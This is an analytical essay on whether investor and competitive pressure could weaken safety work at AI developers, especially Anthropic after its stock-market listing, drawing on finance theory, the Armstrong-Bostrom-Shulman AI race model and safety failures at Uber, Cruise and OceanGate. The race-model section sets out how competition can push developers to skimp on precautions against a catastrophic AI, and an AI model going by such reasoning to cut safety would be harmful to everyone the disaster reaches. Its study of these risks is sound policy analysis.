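Analysts' questions since the listings are one way to check whether investors in AI companies care about margins. On 4 August, eight analysts questioned SpaceX's executives on its first earnings call as a listed company, and most of their questions were about growth (transcript, SpaceX 2026). Goldman Sachs's analyst asked how quickly a backlog of contracts would turn into revenue. Morgan Stanley's asked how confident Elon Musk was of having close to 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, and Deutsche Bank's asked what lay behind a forecast of $100 billion in annualized revenue.

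Two of the questions were indirectly about profitability, though nobody asked for a target margin. Citigroup's analyst asked about SpaceX's large need for capital, and JP Morgan's asked whether the company could keep charging premium prices for the computing power it rents out. None of the eight analysts asked whether Grok, SpaceX's AI model, was safe, but UBS's asked how much capacity the company would have to withhold from paying customers to train it. Musk guessed about 10 per cent.

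The shares then fell by 6 to 8 per cent in after-hours trading. Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha, a research firm, told Fortune (2026) that the reason was capital spending on AI, which was more than double what investors expected. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion against an expected $12.7 billion and operating profit of $2.8 billion against $2.1 billion. The shares rose by 8.1 per cent after those results, even though SpaceX had used up $10 billion of cash in the quarter, $2 billion more than forecast. Two price movements don't prove much, particularly at a company that also launches rockets and sells internet access, but they suggest that investors accept heavy spending when they can see revenue and profit coming from it.

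Analysts who cover Anthropic have forecast its margins from the start. Needham, an investment bank, expects revenue to grow by more than 150 per cent in 2027 and operating margins to exceed 35 per cent over time, according to Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* (2026). Melius expects margins of more than 30 per cent. Before the listing, Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners doubted that Anthropic's profits would last.

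These long-run margins affect safety work because of how Anthropic spends its money. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the computing power that served its customers, but lost about four cents per dollar after all its other costs. To reach a margin above 30 per cent, it therefore has to reduce mainly the share of revenue it spends on research and overheads, which include most of the work on safety. If revenue keeps doubling, that share can shrink even while research budgets rise every year, but if revenue stalls, Anthropic can reach the same margin only by cutting those budgets.

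Some analysts count safety in a company's favour. Patrick Walravens of Citizens listed Anthropic's practice of building safety into its models among his reasons for recommending the shares. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks safety failures could make customers lose trust in the company. He also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow product releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its best models. An investor could reasonably share both concerns, and would then want enough safety to protect sales but be suspicious of anything beyond that.

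### Trying to live up to the price

Michael Jensen, the economist Stein was answering in 1989, later warned about the danger of overvalued shares in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005). He called shares overvalued when the company can't, except by luck, produce the results that would justify their price. Managers can then tell investors the price is too high and take the blame when it falls, or try to produce those results.

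Jensen thought most managers of overvalued companies would try to justify the share price. At first they stretch the accounting rules, use their overvalued shares to buy other companies, and put money into risky projects that investors like, even if those projects are likely to lose money. Since none of this closes the gap between the share price and the company's real value, they take bigger risks, and some resort to fraud. His main example was Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. He estimated that it was worth about $30 billion when the stock market valued it at about $70 billion, and that its managers destroyed the $30 billion while trying to justify the other $40 billion.

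The usual ways of disciplining managers don't help when a company's shares are overvalued. Paying managers in shares gives them more to lose if they tell investors the truth and the price falls. A takeover won't solve the problem either, because a buyer can't profit by paying too much for the company and then bringing its price down to a realistic level.

Anthropic pays people in shares and has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding. All seven of its founders have promised 80 per cent of their shares to charity, but CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* notes that the pledges are not legally binding. The pledges reduce what the founders personally gain from a high share price, but may not reduce their desire for one, since the charities would benefit too.

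Jensen's argument applies only if Anthropic's shares are overvalued, and nobody can be sure of that in advance. Damodaran later raised his estimates of Anthropic's costs and regulatory burden and valued the shares at $77 each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. The price on 1 December was 44 per cent higher, while Enron's share price was more than double what Jensen's figures implied it was worth. Analysts at Baird, Wedbush and other firms think Anthropic's shares are still undervalued.

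But a fair price can also put managers in the position Jensen described. If the company might turn out to be worth $4 trillion or nothing, a sensible price today lies somewhere in between, and in the worse outcomes that price will prove much too high. Managers will often notice that growth is falling short before investors do, and they are in that position until investors notice too.

Jensen was writing about harm to shareholders from bad acquisitions and false accounts, so applying his argument to safety takes a further step. A manager gambling to restore growth could buy a start-up or expand into medicine without endangering anyone. The gamble becomes a safety problem if it involves releasing a powerful model before the company understands it.

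### Racing without shareholders

AI developers would have a reason to hurry even if nobody could buy their shares. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to develop the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

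A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a competitor wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a competitor's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − d. That would give it a score of nearly s − d, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It will therefore overtake whenever s is greater than d/e, and the leader, knowing this, chooses

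s = d/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.4, the chance falls to 50 per cent. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win. Both teams want to avoid the disaster, and neither is careless or misinformed, but the leader risks losing if it takes more precautions than its lead allows.

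In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's full model, more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and so can adding teams, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. They were surprised to find that information also increases the danger, because teams that know how capable they and their competitors are take fewer precautions than teams that don't. This result counts against the hope that openness between developers will calm the race.

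The model assumes a single race with one winner, and no regulator, court or customer that punishes a careless team. Real developers release a new AI model every few months, and one that loses a round can win the next. That should make developers less desperate in each round, but it also gives them many more chances to take small shortcuts. The model is best read as an argument that competition alone can erode safety, and its percentages are not predictions.

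Because the model contains no investors, it separates the effect of competition from that of investor pressure. Government laboratories or charities could race in exactly this way, while a listed monopoly with a very high share price would feel pressure from investors without having competitors. The distinction affects what might help. If competition is the main cause, giving a company a charitable mission or patient owners will achieve little unless its competitors also slow down. If investors are the main cause, an agreement between developers would leave each of them with the same growth targets.

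Anthropic mostly talks about competition. In its registration statement, it claims that it will lose to competitors unless it automates its own research, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Mowshowitz also reads the statement as saying that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, although its chief executive has called for the industry to slow down together. But a registration statement is written for potential investors, and a company has good reason to assure them that it will keep up.

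Competition and Anthropic's valuation both seem to have put pressure on the company in the third quarter. Damodaran attributes its slowdown to OpenAI's gains in market share, a shortage of computing capacity, and businesses switching to cheaper open-source models. The valuation determined how much the lost growth mattered. Anthropic is unusually exposed to competitors. Grandhi reports that models less than six months old produced more than 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, and that many customers have no long-term contract. A developer in that position can't rely on an old product the way Boeing relied on the 737 for decades.

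Investors can also make the race better or worse. They pay for additional teams to enter, and they probably raise enmity, because the losers' shares would collapse. In the model, financial ties between companies lower enmity (e). Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, so Google's shareholders would gain if Anthropic, one of Google DeepMind's main competitors, won. SpaceX, which develops Grok, rents computing power to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month. It is unclear whether these ties affect how researchers at Google or xAI see their competitors.

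### How a growth shortfall could become cost-cutting

Compute commitments, which are long-term contracts to buy or rent computing capacity, can turn a developer's pressure to grow into the pressure to cut costs that people associate with Boeing. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. Broadcom is to receive about $161 billion, Google $121 billion and Amazon $110 billion. Anthropic's purchase contracts alone came to about $314 billion, up from $55 billion at the end of 2025.

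AI developers have to commit to computing capacity early because data centres take time to build. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess how much its customers will want by then. It warned investors that if demand falls short, it must still make many of the payments, regardless of how much capacity it uses. But about 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based charges, which customers can reduce at any time. Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions on Anthropic's technology, have been urging their staff to use in-house alternatives, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

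A hypothetical developer expects $100 billion in revenue next year, has committed $60 billion to computing and has $25 billion in other costs, which leaves a profit of $15 billion. If revenue turns out 20 per cent lower, the computing bill stays the same and the company loses $5 billion. It would have to cut its other costs by a fifth to break even, and by four-fifths to make the profit it promised. Those costs include the salaries of the people who test models and monitor their use.

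Investors would probably make matters worse. Slower growth would lower the share price just when the company needed to sell more shares, and lenders would ask for higher interest. Anthropic's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade. Damodaran treats its computing leases as nearly $500 billion of debt and thinks a young company that isn't yet making money shouldn't borrow at all.

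Anthropic is not close to this point. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to raise another $104.8 billion from its listing and a private sale of shares. About $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months, and roughly $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would take in about $288 billion over that period. Together with its cash and the expected proceeds, that makes about $525 billion, enough to meet the commitments and leave some $77 billion for everything else over more than four years. The company could survive on that, though uncomfortably, provided revenue didn't fall.

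Some of the commitments are also less binding than they appear. From early 2027, Anthropic can end its SpaceX contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. Ben Reitzes of Melius sees Anthropic as a hedge within the AI industry because weaker demand for computing would lower its costs. Cheaper chips would reduce what it pays for capacity it has yet to buy, but not the payments it has already promised.

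A shortfall would also change which kinds of safety work are expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, so any computing power it used for testing was power it couldn't sell. The metal mines that Charles, Johnson and colleagues studied were in a similar position when prices were high, and their injuries rose. After a shortfall, Anthropic would have idle machines it had already paid for, so large safety experiments would cost it almost nothing in lost sales. But it would be short of money for staff and outside testers, much like the cash-starved firms in Cohn and Wardlaw's study.

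A company with idle machines is also tempted to accept customers it would otherwise turn away. Anthropic estimates that customers who were breaking its policies produced 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue between January and September 2026, or around $2 billion. It cut them off in August, when it had other buyers for the capacity. That decision would have been harder if machines had been idle and payments due.

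## Safety failures at young companies valued for growth

A company under pressure to grow can weaken its safeguards to save time, free up capacity or make a good impression, even if it doesn't spend less on them. Three young companies illustrate this. Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), were developing an unfinished technology for a market that barely existed, and their backers were investing in the hope of enormous future sales. OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible, was much smaller, but it depended on raising new money, and no authority had certified its vessel.

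### Uber's second operator

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, said Uber's survival depended on the technology, because a competitor with driverless taxis could undercut a company that had to pay drivers. By early 2018 the group employed more than 1,000 people, and Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, was preparing Uber for a stock market listing in 2019.

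On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the group's test cars, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to step in when the software failed. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

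Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. By December 2018 Uber's engineers had moved their radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, and left Volvo's braking on.

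Uber's software also withheld emergency braking when it calculated that even full braking wouldn't prevent a crash. Uber told investigators early on that it restricted emergency braking to reduce erratic behaviour, according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*. That was reasonable up to a point, because a car that often mistakes harmless objects for obstacles will brake sharply for no reason and may be hit from behind. But sharp braking also makes the ride less comfortable, including for people the company wants to impress. A few days after the crash, The New York Times reported from company documents and interviews that managers in Arizona wanted to give Khosrowshahi a smooth ride when he visited in April. Uber also hoped to offer a driverless service by the end of the year, though its cars were struggling to average 13 miles between human interventions. The NTSB's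 findings don't connect the visit or the deadline with the restricted braking, so that connection is an inference.

There is better evidence about the operators. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber sent out two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made the recording simpler and gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to increase the number of test vehicles. A company that only wanted to save money could have kept the same number of cars on the road with half the staff, whereas Uber wanted more driving from the people it had. (It also paid less in wages for each mile of testing, so we can't rule out thrift altogether.)

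A second operator might well have prevented the crash. The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and in that time a colleague would probably have noticed that the operator was watching television. Uber knew that its operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them doing so and dismissed nine. But managers seldom checked the videos from inside the cars unless someone had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos.

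The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and a failure to deal with automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. The group had no safety division, and its head of operations, who was in charge of getting cars onto the road, was also its safety manager.

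In its statement about the operators, Uber linked the loss of a safeguard to a wish to expand testing, but it didn't link that wish to investors. Uber's plans to go public and Kalanick's view of the technology make a link to investors plausible, but Uber was also far behind its competitors and might have hurried anyway.

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. When testing resumed in December, Uber kept its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour, with two people in each. It had also created a safety department separate from the developers and installed cameras that sounded a chime when drivers looked away. The crash did not deter investors for long. In April 2019 Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit at a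 valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, at the end of 2020.

### What Cruise left out

GM bought Cruise in 2016. By early 2021 investors valued Cruise at about $30 billion, and later that year GM told shareholders that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, and the company was expanding into other American cities.

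On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise maintains that its car could not have avoided hitting her. The car then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to Luu's notes on an outside law firm's investigation. But the company's first explanations to the public and regulators left it out and focused on the other driver (OPB, *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024). Cruise said it had tried to send regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Only part of it got through, which the law firm, Quinn Emanuel, blamed on a poor internet connection (Electrek, 2024).

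Quinn Emanuel concluded that nobody at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists the failings the firm did find, including bad leadership, uncoordinated procedures and an "us versus them" mentality. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, describes executives who treated regulators as adversaries. However, Cruise paid for the investigation, and the lawyers did not interview the regulators. In November 2024 Cruise accepted a $500,000 fine and admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that bad internet was to blame.

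Uber made a specific decision to take a person out of the car. At Cruise, the best-documented failure came after the collision, when the company withheld information that regulators needed to judge whether its cars were safe. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of the cars and Cruise's engineering procedures to technical specialists, so we can't tell from its findings whether a rushed expansion contributed to the car's mistake.

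Growth pressure could explain Cruise's silence. Cruise couldn't expand in California without regulators' permission, so giving them bad news threatened the revenue that GM had promised its shareholders. But Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's leaders and their attitude towards regulators, and didn't attribute either to GM's revenue target. Embarrassment and confusion would be enough to explain much of what happened, and companies with no growth targets also hide accidents.

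California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the safety of the cars and the company's misrepresentations. Cruise then stopped its driverless services everywhere, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise also laid off about a quarter of its staff while GM scaled back its ambitions, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business. The collision had made both problems worse, but GM might have reached the same decision without it, so its withdrawal isn't clear evidence of investors punishing a safety failure.

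### OceanGate and the need to look ready

OceanGate's submersible, the Titan, imploded on its way down to the Titanic on 18 June 2023. All five people on board died, including Stockton Rush, the company's co-founder and chief executive, who was piloting it. The middle section of its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder, whereas builders of deep-diving vessels normally use steel or titanium.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* concludes that OceanGate never confirmed that the finished cylinder was as strong as its designers had assumed. The company therefore didn't know how many dives the hull would survive. It relied on sensors to detect the sound of damage, but had never shown that they would give enough warning for the Titan to reach the surface. The NTSB (2025) also criticized OceanGate's engineering and its analysis of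 the sensor data.

Rush argued that the Titan was too innovative for the usual certification, and he structured the company to avoid US regulations, according to GeekWire. In January 2018 his director of marine operations, David Lochridge, challenged the hull's testing and asked for proof of its strength. Rush fired him soon after. A replacement hull made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before OceanGate took passengers down to 3,840 metres in it. These details come from the Coast Guard's investigation, parts of which appear in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*.

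In a section of its report covering staff turnover and money, the U.S. Coast Guard (2025) concluded that OceanGate needed the Titan to "appear fully operational" to keep attracting investors, and that this need directly affected several decisions in 2023, as The Washington Times (2025) reports. This is an official finding that pressure to raise capital influenced the company's decisions, and there is much less equivalent evidence about Boeing.

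One of those decisions followed a loud bang that people inside the Titan heard as it surfaced in July 2022. Investigators now suspect that layers of the hull had begun to separate. OceanGate left the vessel in a car park in Newfoundland through the winter instead of taking it home to Everett, Washington, and inspecting the whole hull. The outdoor storage probably made the damage worse, and Jalopnik's *Everything OceanGate Did To Doom Titan Submersible* describes it as an attempt to save money. The following season OceanGate towed the Titan to its dive sites on a floating platform, exposing it to more knocks from the waves.

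Phil Brooks, OceanGate's engineering director, left early in 2023. He testified at the Coast Guard's hearing that the company was under severe financial stress and that safety was suffering as a result, GeekWire reported. OceanGate had asked staff to go without pay for a time. Brooks thought nobody had agreed, but a colleague said that she and Rush had delayed their own pay, according to ABC 17 News. Brooks also said that he had wanted to postpone a trip because of dangerous weather, but managers overruled him because customers had already paid, according to gCaptain.

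This evidence explains OceanGate's final year better than its early decisions. Rush had chosen carbon fibre, turned away from certification and dismissed Lochridge by early 2018, but the Coast Guard's strongest statements about money concern 2022 and 2023. Lack of money helps to explain why OceanGate kept using a damaged hull. Rush's own explanation for the original design, that rules held back innovation, seems at least as good as lack of money.

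Rush was OceanGate's main investor as well as its chief executive and chief pilot, so no outside owner was giving him orders. He lent the company significant sums in 2022 and 2023, and the Coast Guard concluded that he had sidelined the board. He also trusted the Titan enough to dive in it himself, so he can't simply have been knowingly trading his passengers' lives for money. A chief executive who sincerely believes in a product may be harder to stop than a cynical one, because he can dismiss every warning as timidity.

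The implosion ended the company. Lochridge had complained to the federal workplace-safety agency in 2018, but the agencies responsible didn't investigate in time. Canada's marine regulator knew that the Titan was operating out of St. John's but didn't know that it wasn't registered in any country.

### How the route differs from Boeing's

Boeing's managers cut test hours from a programme that had already defined what its engineers should check. Uber and OceanGate had never built many of the safety processes that Boeing was weakening. Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan. OceanGate's manual required a director of safety, but investigators couldn't find anyone who held the post. Uber's group was three years old at the time of the Tempe crash, and the company later estimated that a full safety management system would take four to five years to set up. A company that doubles its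 operations in a year can outgrow its safety staff even if it doesn't dismiss any of them.

At least two of these companies faced deadlines, as Boeing did. Rush pressed his engineers to meet ambitious dates, and he had the Titan's 3,500-pound front dome fastened with four bolts instead of 18 because it took less time. The dome fell off during a recovery in 2021, but nobody was hurt. Uber wanted a driverless service by the end of 2018.

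Demonstrations seem to matter more at young companies than at Boeing, which had decades of 737 flights behind it and contracts with its customers. Investors in an unfinished technology have to judge it mostly by what the company can show them. This gives managers a reason to hide signs that the product isn't ready, such as a safeguard that stops the car every few minutes or a submersible in pieces on a workshop floor. In *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, Jensen expected managers to take risks to live up to a share price. OceanGate had no share price to defend, but it was under similar pressure to meet the claims it was making to investors.

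People at all these companies also treated some safeguards as obstacles. Boeing saw simulator training that way, Uber restricted hard braking because false alarms disrupted the drive, and Rush thought certification slowed innovation. Each objection had some merit, since false alarms are dangerous and rules written for steel hulls may not suit a new material. The mistake was to drop the safeguard before they had an adequate replacement. Uber relied on its operator to brake, then took away the colleague who might have kept her attentive.

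The harm also came sooner than at Boeing. Uber's crash happened less than six months after it switched to single operators, whereas the first MAX crash came six years after Boeing cut its avionics testing. A company that tests an unreliable product in public learns about its mistakes faster, but those mistakes hurt people outside the company.

Outside checks were weak in every case but one. Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars, and the safety reports that the federal government requested were voluntary. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended making the reports compulsory for testers (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2020). Only Cruise needed a state permit that officials could suspend, and they suspended it 22 days after the collision. No investor publicly stopped any of the three companies before someone was hurt.

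### The companies that nobody investigated

These cases show that growth pressure can contribute to the loss of safeguards, but we can't infer from them how often it does, because each is famous for having gone wrong.

Imagine 1,000 young companies with dangerous products, 900 of them under intense pressure to grow. Suppose the pressure is harmless, and every company has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster over ten years. On average there will be ten disasters, nine of them at companies under pressure. A writer who studies only the disasters will find pressure in 90 per cent of cases. Now suppose that pressure triples the risk. The companies under pressure will average 27 disasters and the others one, so the writer will find it in 96 per cent of cases. Three case studies are too few to distinguish 90 per cent from 96. To learn whether pressure matters, we would have to compare accident rates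 at companies with more and less of it, as the injury studies did for companies near an earnings target.

Investigators make the problem worse by opening only the files of failed companies. Plenty of successful companies may also have internal messages about skipped tests and demanding bosses, but nobody has had a reason to read them.

Waymo is the obvious company to compare with Uber and Cruise because it was developing the same technology in some of the same cities. It began as a Google project in 2009 and belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026, so it has also faced high expectations.

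In 2013 Google let employees try a system that drove on motorways while they supervised it. Cameras showed some of them using their phones or putting on make-up, and one fell asleep. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had responded by dropping the product and working only on cars that needed no human supervisor. It could have sold the supervised system years before those cars. Uber had similar evidence about inattentive operators before the Tempe crash and reacted by disciplining individuals.

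Waymo continued to use human supervisors in its own tests. It had talked publicly about driverless rides, but when it launched a commercial service near Phoenix in December 2018, it kept trained operators in the cars. It opened a service without them to the general public there in October 2020.

A study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the comparison depends on estimates of how human drivers would have performed on the same roads, but the method alone is unlikely to explain so large an advantage. The study is much weaker evidence about deaths alone. Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with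 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo also recalled its software in 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

Waymo's record is evidence against the idea that growth pressure inevitably ruins safety. It doesn't show how common such companies are, because Waymo was chosen for its success, just as the other three were chosen for their failures. Waymo also had an advantage over its competitors. Alphabet's advertising profits covered all its costs until it first took outside money in 2020, so for its first decade it didn't need to impress new investors. However, Cruise failed even though GM, which backed it, also had plenty of money.

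Waymo's other advantage was its lead. When Uber was aiming for 13 miles between interventions, Waymo was reporting an average of nearly 5,600 miles in its California tests. The two companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but those differences can't explain most of the gap. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a large lead leaves room for precautions. That could explain Waymo's patience and Uber's haste without assuming that either company had better people or gentler investors. If this explanation is right, a frontier AI developer whose competitors are a few months behind has less room for caution than Waymo had, however much money it raises.

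## What investors can enforce, before and after a stock market listing

Investors discipline a company through its share price, the supply of new money, votes and contract terms. Some of these powers grow and others shrink when the company lists on a stock market. Founders who keep most of the votes can leave other investors' votes with almost no effect.

### How Boeing's shareholders used their powers

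Boeing's shares were widely held, and each carried one vote. In April 2019, seven weeks after the second crash, shareholders cast about a third of their votes for a proposal to stop the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, from also chairing the board, so it failed. The board separated the two roles itself in October and dismissed him in December. Boeing's share price had risen after the first crash, but it fell by about 11 per cent in the two trading days after the second.

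Withholding money from Boeing would have had no effect while it was returning cash to shareholders. It needed large sums only after regulators had grounded the MAX and the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel. Even then, investors lent it $25 billion in a single bond sale in April 2020.

Pay probably influenced Boeing's executives more than any shareholder vote. Boeing based their annual bonuses on cash flow, earnings per share and revenue, and some of their share awards on how its returns to shareholders compared with those of other companies. Executives paid this way have reasons to do what shareholders want without being told to. That may be why the House committee found so little direct evidence of shareholders putting pressure on executives.

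Shareholders can also sue directors on a company's behalf. Pension funds from New York and Colorado did this in Delaware, accusing Boeing's board of never setting up a way to monitor the safety of its aircraft. No board committee was responsible for safety, and the directors did not discuss it regularly. A judge let the case go ahead in September 2021, and two months later the directors settled for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience of aviation safety. The case may have made other boards more careful, but it came after 346 deaths, and the directors' insurers paid the whole settlement.

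### OpenAI under private investors

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors had no vote on who ran the company. A non-profit controlled it, and Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. On 17 November the directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. He was reinstated within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

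Many of the people who objected to Altman's dismissal had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered to hire its staff. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. But the board had told them very little about its reasons, and many were loyal to Altman, so we can't tell how much the share sale influenced them.

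In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI under a contract that let it cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't reorganize its for-profit business by the end of the year. The old structure capped the profits of investors such as Microsoft at up to 100 times what they put in. The $20 billion at risk was as much as the annualized revenue Altman expected OpenAI to reach that December.

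SoftBank's terms gave OpenAI a strong reason to reorganize by December 2025. OpenAI finished in October, and SoftBank paid in full. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware limited what the reorganization could do. In May, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control, so investors got less than it had originally planned to give them. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety.

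### Employees who own shares

Rules that protect a board from shareholders don't protect it from pressure by employees, because no corporate charter can take away their right to resign. The company keeps the same engineers and computers when an outside investor sells shares, but when a leading researcher resigns, it loses knowledge that a competitor may gain.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls such people "superstakeholders" because a company can't do without them and they also have a large stake in its future profits. Microsoft was another, as both investor and supplier. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic tried to protect their missions by weakening shareholders, but that this left employees and technology partners free to push for profit. AI developers are unusually exposed to this pressure because few people can do the work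 and few companies can supply the computing power.

The argument explains the events of 2023 well, but it depends on employees mostly siding with profit. Staff who joined a company for its mission might threaten to leave over a reckless release, as OpenAI's staff did over Altman's firing. But if they own shares, a walkout could destroy much of their own wealth.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, and only Classes A and N give their holders a financial stake.

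| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, earlier investors, staff and founders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

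The single Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent however many new shares Anthropic issues. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of the seven can normally decide. If they can't form a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Public shareholders could therefore decide an ordinary vote only if the founders were deadlocked. The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express lists holdings that total about 1.7 billion, including some options, or roughly an eighth of the company.

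The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. Its appointees have formed a majority since April 2026, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics. The founders have enough votes to elect the other three, so public shareholders can't elect a director the founders oppose. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself. It would have to act through the directors it elects.

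It is unclear what would happen if the trust and the founders disagreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* raises the possibility that the trustees decide the founders no longer care enough about safety. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

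If Mowshowitz is right, the arrangement protects caution well when the founders want it. They could hold back a model for a year, and angry shareholders could not vote to stop them. The protection is much weaker when only the trust wants caution, because the founders could appeal to employees whose shares, and whose charities' shares, would lose value.

If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, their control ends after a 450-day transition, when Anthropic takes back the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its right to elect most of the board. Directors would then serve three-year terms and come up for election in three groups, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so Class A shareholders would need several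 years to replace all the directors they elect.

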